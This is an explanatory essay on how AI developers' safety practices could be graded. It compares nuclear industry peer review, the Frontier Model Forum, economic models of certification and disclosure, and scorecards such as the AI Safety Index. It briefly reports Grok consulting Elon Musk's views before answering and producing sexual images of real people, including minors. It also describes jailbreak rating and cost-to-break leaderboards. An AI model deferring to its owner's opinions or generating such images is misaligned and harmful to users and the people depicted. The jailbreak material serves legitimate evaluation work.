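The effect of the criticism is unclear. xAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed. It adjusted Grok 4's instructions after users found the model looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company later published a model card for Grok 4, dated 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the launch. Marks and Barak may have helped prompt its publication, but journalists were also asking for a card.

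In 2026, many employees criticised the whole industry instead. More than 1,300 of them, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow the automated development of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to such concerns, though that summer's security incidents would have been reason enough. Nobody can dismiss such a letter as an attack on a competitor, but it doesn't help readers judge which company is the most careless.

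### How nuclear operators grade each other

American nuclear operators formally review each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential panel had recommended creating the institute, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects the same plants separately. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) includes INPO's own account of how the institute works.

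A team visits each plant about every two years, alternating between full peer reviews and smaller check-ups. Full reviews usually involve 18 to 25 experts. They watch crews at work and in simulated emergencies, and compare what they see with written standards on subjects such as maintenance, fire protection and safety culture. A check-up may need as few as four people, but INPO sends more if the plant has been doing badly. INPO has about 305 permanent staff. Operators also lend it employees for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025.

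After a check-up, the team rates the plant from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the operator's chief executive. INPO doesn't publish the ratings. Members mustn't pass its reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage. INPO argues that plant staff wouldn't speak frankly without this protection.

Chief executives have seen each other's results, however. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees describes annual meetings at which its president showed them the latest ratings for every operator by name, so everyone in the room knew whose were poor. INPO still holds an annual conference for chief executives, but it now says members shouldn't share the details of a plant's evaluation, so the practice may have changed.

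A bad rating can also raise an operator's insurance rates, because INPO gives its reports to the operators' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If an operator doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the operator's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the operator to report it, and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the operator doesn't.

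INPO is much less independent of the companies it assesses than an outside evaluator would be. Members' dues provide most of its annual budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives sit on its board. In 2007, all 14 board members were chief executives or presidents of the operators, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the chief executives on the board "expect us to be demanding of their performance". They have good reason to want this, because a serious accident at any plant would threaten all of them.

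American plants have become much safer and more reliable since 1979. INPO takes some of the credit and probably deserves it, but regulation and decades of experience must have helped too, and there is no group of American plants outside INPO to compare with. Secrecy also makes INPO's record harder to judge. In an account dated January 2025, INPO wrote that its goal of halving the number of events that could lead to something worse was "proving to be challenging". A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't check them against the plants' results.

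### What AI developers lack

AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators. Some American utilities now compete in certain areas, but an engineer from a plant in Georgia has little to gain from giving a plant in Illinois a bad mark. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers. INPO can also borrow reviewers from 22 member companies, whereas the United States has only about five leading AI developers.

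Nuclear operators have also agreed on what good practice is. INPO writes its standards with them, and all of its stations report the same kinds of data. AI developers have no such common standard, so a visiting team would first have to decide which rules to apply. INPO has had more than 45 years to learn what goes wrong in a nuclear plant, while some of the practices an AI reviewer would examine are only a few months old.

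AI developers also face less pressure to act on a bad review. They have no collective insurer that reads confidential reviews and adjusts their rates. They also don't need a federal licence to train or release a model, so a developer that ignored its peers would not have to fear a regulator like the NRC. When a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for the oil industry in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body should be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. Much of that regulation would have to be created first for AI.

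AI developers have some of what INPO relies on. They can easily afford $110 million a year, and they too share a reputation, so confidential peer review might help them fix problems.

AI developers would still have to let competitors see how they work. INPO has met this problem with start-ups designing new kinds of reactor, which compete on their technology and want to protect it. Place says INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them just to be able to talk. In this respect, AI developers resemble the reactor start-ups more than the utilities that founded INPO.

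## Why industry coalitions publish shared categories and not grades

AI developers already have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, though it does much less than INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes definitions, lists of risks and descriptions of common practice, but it has never published a grade for a member.

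### What the Forum does

Each of the six companies has one seat on the board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and most of the directors work in policy or public affairs. The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of INPO's budget. Members' dues supplied nearly all of the 2024 revenue. About a fifth of its spending that year went on legal fees, according to a copy of the Forum's tax return on the website Siviq, although any new organisation needs lawyers.

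The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's founding members and several philanthropists paid for. One grant went towards the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics can use the test to compare companies' models. The founding members have therefore helped pay for a grading tool, although the Forum itself doesn't grade anyone.

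The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for joining. A company must have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and must show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside evaluations and promise at least three years of funding. These conditions are the closest thing the Forum has to a grade, and every member has met them.

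By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Several are taxonomies, and none has a title that suggests a grade or ranking. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, sorts safety tests by method (benchmarks, red-teaming, and controlled trials in which only some people get access to a model) and by purpose. The purposes are to find the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, to see how well the safeguards work, and to measure how much the model helps a person do something dangerous. A companion brief sorts biological safety tests by method and subject.

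The Forum's newest product comes closer to grading. In November 2026, it released a system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares the system to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to find and use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes supportive statements from five members but not from Meta, and the reason is unclear. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking comments until 21 December.

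The rating applies only to the attack, so the company whose model failed gets no grade. Someone could still rank developers by counting the severe jailbreaks found in each one's models, but the count would be misleading if attackers spent more time on some models than others.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have some of the evidence they would need to grade each other. In March 2025, they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks in confidence, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

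### How much its report on outside assessment leaves to each company

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) covers outside assessments, the work that could most easily produce grades, and sorts them by what they do for the developer.

In confirmation, an assessor checks the developer's own work by rerunning tests, examining whether they measure the right thing, or reviewing the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey is an example. In robustness assessments, outsiders choose their own methods, which can include attacking the safeguards. Supplementation gives the developer expertise or staff it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists, and usually doesn't involve judging the developer's claims.

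These distinctions are useful because a company that says "outside experts tested the model" may have hired people who helped its own team but never checked its conclusions.

The Forum recommends that assessors have independent judgement, clear methods, relevant expertise and good security. It leaves nearly everything else to the developer, which chooses when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. If a model is far from a dangerous level of capability, assessors may only need to confirm selected results, although the developer's own tests usually establish how far away the model is. Even an "open-ended" assessment can use the company's own employees if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need. It sets no minimum level of access and doesn't ask companies to publish what assessors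 find.

The Forum presents the report as a description of current practice and admits that assessors' differing methods make results hard to compare. It lists as future work the standard methods that would allow "meaningful comparisons across providers". There were few qualified assessors in 2025, and strict rules might have forced companies to keep using poor tests. But the Forum could have recommended publishing assessors' findings without first agreeing on a method.

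### Why a list passes and a ranking fails

A simple model helps explain this record. Suppose five developers form a coalition that acts only if nobody objects. They consider publishing a safety ranking or a list of categories.

| Developer | Ranking | Ranking that also increases trust in AI | List of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safest) | +20 | +25 | +1 |
| B | +10 | +15 | +1 |
| C | 0 | +5 | +1 |
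| D | −10 | −5 | +1 |
| E (least safe) | −20 | −15 | +1 |

*Change in each developer's yearly profit, in millions of dollars. The numbers are made up.*

In the first case, the ranking only moves customers from one developer to another, so D and E lose and block it. In the second, the ranking also brings in new customers, and the five together gain $25 million. Three would vote for it, but D and E would still block it. The list of categories saves everyone a little time explaining tests to regulators, so it passes.

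In theory, A, B and C could pay D and E to accept the more valuable ranking, since A, B and C would gain $45 million from it and D and E would lose only $20 million. But paying the least safe developers for their cooperation would be hard to defend in public.

The developers might also agree if nobody knew who would come last. If each had an equal chance of finishing in any place, it would expect to gain $5 million from the second kind of ranking. But real developers have a fair idea of where they would finish. Four of the Forum's members have already seen their grades in the Future of Life Institute's index.

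The Frontier Model Forum may not need unanimous consent. According to its tax return, each voting member has the right to appoint a director, but the return doesn't describe how the directors vote. But majority voting might not change much, because an unhappy member could leave and the Forum would lose its fees. Members' fees fund the organisation, according to its *Our mission* page, and $3 million from six members is an average of $500,000 each. A ranking would also be less useful if the lowest-placed companies had left.

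A list of categories can hurt some members too. If the list treated control over how customers use a model as an essential safeguard, it would count against a member that lets customers download its models. That member would want to remove the category or word it loosely. Because the list needs members' consent, it tends to use broad categories and phrases such as "where appropriate", which appears several times in the Forum's report on outside assessment.

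The Forum was not created to give grades, which is part of a simpler explanation for why it doesn't. The other part, that safety testing is too immature for grades, has become less convincing for jailbreaks. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

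Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sit on the Forum's board. The model predicts that Google would have objected if anyone there had proposed publishing these results. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone ever did.

### Lenient certifiers and coarse grades

A coalition could try something milder than a ranking, such as certifying developers that meet a minimum standard. But developer E has no reason to agree unless it will be certified too, so the coalition has to set the standard low enough for E to pass.

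Such a certificate can be valuable to companies even if it gives readers no information. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) shows why. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and only the seller knows how much. A certifier with no competitors offers a certificate to anyone who pays, and buyers assume that products without one are worthless. If every seller buys a certificate, certified products are worth $50 on average, so each seller will pay up to $50 for the certificate. Even the seller of a $100 product pays, because buyers would otherwise think it worthless. The certifier can collect nearly all the money without telling buyers which products are better.

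Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal much more. But in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argue that a company free to choose its certifier will look for the friendliest one that can still persuade its customers.

Suppose customers will use a model only if they are at least 80% sure it is safe, and that assessors pass every safe model but also some unsafe ones. If customers are already 75% sure that a well-known developer's model is safe, the developer can use an assessor that passes as many as 75% of unsafe models. If they are only 40% sure about another developer's model, its assessor can pass no more than about 17% of unsafe ones. Developers with good reputations can therefore use more lenient assessors, which is a reason to be wary when a coalition of famous companies lets each member choose its own.

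In *Coarse Grades* (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen show that a certifier may inform the public more by reporting only "pass" than by publishing exact scores, because more companies take part. A mediocre company might avoid an assessor that would publish its score of 55 out of 100, but apply for a certificate that doesn't distinguish 55 from 95. This works only if the pass mark is high enough to exclude somebody, and setting such a mark is difficult for a coalition that needs everyone's consent.

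### Why the safest developer doesn't just publish its own score

Developer A doesn't need permission to publish its own results. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how one company's disclosure could force the others to follow. Economists now call this argument unravelling.

Suppose five developers deserve safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If none publishes its score, readers assume that each deserves the average of 50. The best developer then publishes its 90. The average for the other four is now 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That lowers the average for the remaining three to 30, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish. The developer with 30 then publishes to avoid being confused with the worst. Readers can now infer that the last developer is hiding a bad score, so staying silent doesn't help it. If this happened in AI, a coalition's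 veto over grades wouldn't matter.

Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels, so some shoppers hadn't realized that a dressing without a label was likely to be high in fat. Similarly, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), that participants who received no information from a sender weren't suspicious enough about what the sender was hiding.

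AI developers have partly given in to pressure to publish documents whose absence outsiders would notice and hold against them. Anyone can check whether a company has a safety framework, and every member of the Frontier Model Forum has now published one, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Critics also treated Grok 4's missing system card as a bad sign.

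The argument is much weaker for the quality of a company's safety work, partly because there is no common scale. Suppose one developer scores 90 for resisting jailbreaks and 40 for resisting prompt injection, while another has the opposite scores. Each can publish its 90 and withhold its 40. Readers can't safely assume that a missing score is bad, because there are dozens of possible tests and no developer publishes results for all of them. They also can't tell whether a company did badly on a test or never ran it.

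Verification is also expensive. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), Boyan Jovanovic showed that unravelling can stop early if disclosure has a cost. Suppose the expense of proving a score to outsiders hurts a developer as much as losing 25 points of reputation. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish. The developer with 50 would be left with 25 if it published, but readers will assume it deserves 30 if it stays silent. It therefore doesn't publish, and neither do the two below it.

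According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who want to repeat a developer's tests of an AI model may need a nearly identical version of that model, the exact questions, the scoring rules, and a lot of time and computing power. Even then, the model may answer differently the second time. Checking whether safety staff have real authority is harder still.

Outsiders have supplied both the scale and the test on narrower questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* page shows how well 54 models resist requests for help with chemical weapons. Single attempts got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. Readers can see this difference without either company having to publish anything. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data, so readers have to trust its testing.

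### A consortium that does grade models

MLCommons seems to be an exception to the claim that industry groups don't publish grades. It is a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, best known for testing how fast AI systems run. In December 2024, it published safety grades for named models using its AILuminate benchmark. Google and Microsoft helped develop the benchmark and had models graded on it.

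AILuminate covers twelve kinds of hazard:

- violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy violations and intellectual property violations
- sexual content, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law

Version 1.0 used 12,000 hidden prompts for official testing and another 12,000 for practice. A group of AI models judged whether each answer broke the benchmark's rules. MLCommons then compared each tested system's share of rule-breaking answers with that of a reference system built from two of the safer small models that anyone could download.

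A model earned "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers broke the rules. "Very Good" meant less than 0.5 times the reference system's rate, "Good" 0.5 to 1.5 times, "Fair" up to 3 times, and "Poor" anything worse.

These grades are broad. If the reference system broke the rules 2% of the time, a model with 120 bad answers out of 12,000 and one with 360 would both get a "Good". A "Very Good" model could have from 12 to just under 120 bad answers.

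No model got "Excellent" in the first results. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "Very Good", as did smaller models from Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got "Good". The only "Poor" went to OLMo, a research model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. All these models are now out of date.

MLCommons doesn't appear to have named any developer that refused to take part. A company missing from the results may have declined, or MLCommons may not have tested it. Readers therefore can't treat a missing grade as a failure, which the unravelling argument requires them to do.

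AILuminate shows that an industry group can publish grades, but it had several advantages over a coalition of five rivals. MLCommons has more than 125 members and affiliates, including chip makers and universities that had no models to be graded. A bad result applied to one model, which the developer could improve or replace. The grades were also broad enough that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta could all get respectable marks for their best-known models. The consent model therefore applies best to groups in which every member would receive a grade, such as the Forum.

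### What shared categories make possible

Without common categories, people can't compare grades even if companies publish them. Suppose one developer reports that its model gave dangerous answers to 30% of harmful requests and another reports 3%. If the first tested its model before adding safeguards and the second afterwards, the numbers don't show which product is safer. The Forum's taxonomy gives these tests different names, so a reader who knows which test each company ran can tell that the results aren't comparable.

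Before MLCommons could grade anything, its staff and volunteers also had to define the twelve hazards and decide what counted as a bad answer to each prompt. In software security, CVSS similarly gave companies a common way to score the severity of a flaw, and public databases now attach those scores to flaws in named products.

The Frontier Model Forum wants its own categories to shape official standards. In a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum (2025) described its technical reports as a consensus among member companies. It recommended that the institute use them in a planned standard for testing AI, and then send a draft to the international bodies that write such standards. This could help outside regulators and auditors, who could then require every developer to report the same kinds of test in the same way.

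Publishing shared categories would also let the companies influence what others grade them on. The Forum focuses on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its categories for outside assessment mostly concern tests of models and their safeguards. They would be little help in grading whether a company's safety staff can stop a release.

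## How outside groups score developers from public evidence

Several outside groups grade AI developers using public documents and whatever else the companies agree to tell them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers an unusually wide range of subjects, so it is a good example of how graders arrive at a safety grade.

### From 37 indicators to one grade

The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly by their models' April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It then collected facts about each company for 37 indicators, grouped into six domains.

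| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's policy identifies, measures and reduces risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling much more capable AI, safety research |
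| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, signed commitments, positions on regulation |

Staff put the facts for each domain into a grading sheet. Most came from public sources such as system cards, research papers and news reports. On 20 April the institute also emailed each company 35 questions about things companies seldom publish, such as how they treat whistleblowers and what financial ties they have to their outside testers. Staff explained the relevant Chinese, European and American rules in the sheets, partly so that reviewers wouldn't misjudge Chinese companies, which tend to follow government standards instead of publishing voluntary commitments.

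The seven reviewers got the sheets on 3 June. Most are university researchers in AI or its governance, and one runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise, so some grades rest on fewer than seven opinions. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. One reviewer could treat a wrongful-death lawsuit as decisive while another relied mostly on benchmark scores.

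The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Because the domains have equal weight, an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If the reviewers treated all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up about 4.2% of the final score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators about 1.7%.

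### Why Anthropic's letters don't average to its score

In its two-page summary, the institute gives Anthropic a C+ (2.3 on the institute's scale) for risk assessment, B- (2.7) for current harms, B- (2.7) for safety frameworks, D+ (1.3) for existential safety, B (3.0) for governance and B+ (3.3) for information sharing. These values average 2.55, but Anthropic's published score is 2.66.

The difference comes from rounding. Suppose three reviewers give a company B-, B- and C+ in one domain. The grades average 2.57, below the 2.7 needed for a B-, so the company gets a C+. A reader who works backwards from that letter uses 2.3, while the institute uses 2.57 to calculate the overall score.

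The Future of Life Institute calls the values "grade boundaries", and its results are consistent with always rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is closer to a D- than to an F, yet both got the lower letter. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the company's letter grades, as rounding down would produce.

Rounding also explains OpenAI's drop from C+ to C, because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and the boundary is at 2.3. A change of 0.03 in an average of several people's opinions is too small to show that OpenAI's safety practices got worse. The Future of Life Institute itself calls the result a C+ at one point in the full report.

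### Scores since the first edition

The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. The next three editions used similar indicators and the same scale.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
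| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

*Overall scores in the AI Safety Index, where an A+ is 4.3.*

The top three developers have kept their places in all three editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic's overall score has hardly changed, although its governance grade fell from A- in summer 2025 to B- that winter, then rose to B in 2026.

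Scores near the bottom are less stable. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half within a year, though it got an F for its safety framework every time. It seems more likely that the reviewers judged thin evidence differently, though DeepSeek's practices may have changed that much. The summer 2026 edition also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and military use, so scores in that domain aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

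### Changing the weights

The six domains have equal weight, but readers who disagree with that can recalculate the overall score. No weighting of the letter grades can reverse the order of the top three, because Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. The unrounded scores would put OpenAI first only if risk assessment got almost all the weight. All three companies got a C+ in that domain, but the institute says that OpenAI led, so its unrounded score must be higher.

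Meta's fourth place is less secure. It got a D- (0.7) for current harms, and one reviewer pointed to a $375 million jury finding against it over children's safety. Sixth-placed Alibaba Cloud got a C- (1.7) in the same domain, partly because of unexpectedly good benchmark results. Across the other five domains, Meta's grades average 1.12 and Alibaba's 0.48.

If current harms gets a weight of *w* and the other five domains share the rest equally, Meta scores 0.7*w* + 1.12(1 − *w*) and Alibaba scores 1.7*w* + 0.48(1 − *w*). The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.64/1.64, or about 39%, and Alibaba scores higher when *w* is above that.

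Current harms now has a weight of about 17%. A school choosing a chatbot might well want to more than double that, but someone worried mainly about losing control of future systems would not. The 39% is a rough figure because it is based on rounded letter grades. With equal weights, those grades would put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai, the reverse of the published order.

### What other scorecards measure

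Other groups grade something narrower, such as transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their main models and how people use them. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and its effects once it is on sale.

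The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked companies to report on their own practices and compiled the information itself for six that didn't, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Companies could then clarify their answers or disclose more. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. IBM's score reflects how much it disclosed, and a company could disclose just as much about a dangerous model.

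SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

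Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best-scoring framework for each criterion. The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Most of the frameworks got zero for having an executive responsible for risk, while Anthropic's got 75%. This result helps answer companies that call higher standards impractical, since each of these commitments already appears in at least one competitor's framework.

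Other academics have used easier tests. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published results from a group of 15 researchers who scored companies on 42 policies from a British government list of good practices. The best company met 82% of them. Much of the gap between this figure and SaferAI's 34% comes from the choice of standard, so comparing percentages from different scorecards is of little use. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a list of recommended risk-management practices and found that the four followed it to varying degrees, according to eWeek.

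AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies on how well they were preparing for extreme risks. In July 2025, Anthropic had 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, while no other company had more than 5%. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman published his weights, which ranged from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. OpenAI beat Google DeepMind on sharing information about risks, which counted for only 8% of the total score. Raising that weight to about 23%, and shrinking the others in proportion, would have put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind overall.

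### Keeping track of promises

A scorecard can also show whether companies do what they said they would. Stein-Perlman ran a second site, AISafetyClaims.org, that examined companies' claims about the safety of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, as of July 2026 he had not updated either site since September 2025. A tracker that depends on one person can easily fall behind, and a company can change its policy several times in ten months.

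Vague promises are a bigger problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company can keep a promise to consider a pause just by discussing one, but it clearly breaks a promise to pause at a stated threshold if it reaches the threshold and continues. A tracker that only counts broken promises would therefore favour companies that never made a clear one.

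Companies can also weaken a promise before it is due. SaferAI's researchers found several frameworks whose later versions were less specific or less strict, often without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company lists its changes and explains them.

The AI Safety Index gives some credit just for signing commitments, including those from the 2024 Seoul summit. xAI had signed them before it released Grok 4 without a system card, so its score would rise if graders counted signatures and fall if they checked what the company did next.

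### Where the rankings agree

Five companies appear in all four of the scorecards below.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Position among these five companies only. The Transparency Index grades Google as a whole.*

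Anthropic comes first and xAI last in all four ratings, though in July 2025 the AI Safety Index still had xAI above Meta. The order in between depends on what the graders measured. SaferAI scored Meta's written framework (22%) slightly higher than Google DeepMind's (20%), but Google DeepMind was far ahead of Meta on AI Lab Watch, where research and testing counted for more.

The two indexes disagree more about DeepSeek. It came second from last in the AI Safety Index in 2026. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave it 32 out of 100 and ranked it above Meta. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and developers that do so tend to score better on transparency, but reviewers looking for a safety framework give little credit for releasing models this way.

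The agreement among the four rankings is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because the graders borrow from each other. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence SaferAI collected, though its own reviewers do the scoring. It also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. If SaferAI overlooked a document or AI Lab Watch missed a paper, the same mistake could affect two scorecards.

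### Disclosure or safety

Critics can fairly object that these scorecards reward companies for publishing documents. In the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, the five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) all ranked above the four that didn't.

The pattern is even clearer with Meta and xAI. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that in December 2025, Meta was the only one of the five American companies that didn't answer the survey. For the next edition, Meta answered and rose to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell to seventh. xAI already had an F for current harms, so the scandal over Grok producing sexual images of real people, including minors, couldn't lower that grade. Its biggest drops were from C to D for information sharing and from D to F for governance, where disclosure probably matters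 most.

That doesn't prove that answering the survey improved anyone's grade. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and done more testing, and companies with good practices have more reason to describe them. But the institute admits that it can't always tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough about this.

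Comparing the grades with tests of the models themselves can help show whether the grades reflect more than paperwork. In FAR.AI's test of how much it costs to break a model's safeguards, the Anthropic and OpenAI models held up and xAI's was cheap to break, as their index scores would suggest. Google's model was just as cheap to break, although Google DeepMind scored three times as high as xAI. The comparison covers only four models and one kind of attack. It suggests that the index partly reflects how models behave, but that a buyer shouldn't rely on it for any one risk.

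There is also a good argument for grading disclosure. Outsiders can't correct a company's mistakes if they can't see its methods, and published test results give critics something to check. The Transparency Index is at least clear that it measures disclosure. The AI Safety Index combines disclosure with evidence of actual harm, so two companies could get a D for quite different reasons. Readers can look at the separate domains and the reviewers' comments to see which reason applies.

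Evaluators who work inside a company can check some of what it says against internal records, but no public scorecard can.

### How much the reviewers disagree

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A company averages 2.0 if four reviewers all give it a C, or if they give it an A, a B, a D and an F. The first company is fairly clearly mediocre, while the experts disagree widely about the second.

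Reviewers sometimes disagree. In judging governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. The lack of reports could mean that a company treats its staff well or that its staff are afraid to speak, and the reviewers had no way to find out which.

The choice of reviewers can also affect scores. One of the seven was new in the summer 2026 edition. If all seven grade every domain, replacing one with somebody who grades a full letter lower would reduce a company's score in each domain, and therefore its overall score, by about 0.14 points. That is nearly five times the drop that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+. In a domain with only four reviewers, the same replacement would reduce the domain score by 0.25 points.

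A reviewer who is harsh on everyone lowers all the scores together, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the letter grades. A reviewer who is harsh on one company is a bigger problem, and readers could detect it only from each reviewer's grades. The institute could publish those without naming the reviewers. SaferAI has gone further by publishing a score, its reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can identify the exact judgement they dispute. The Leverhulme group put its scores in an open spreadsheet, where readers can change them and see how the totals change.

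### A publisher that campaigns

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios noted that several of the reviewers also have serious concerns about advanced AI.

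Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are directly about the institute: whether the company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed the superintelligence statement. Grading a company on whether it supports the grader's campaign is hard to justify, because a company might reasonably oppose a ban and still be careful.

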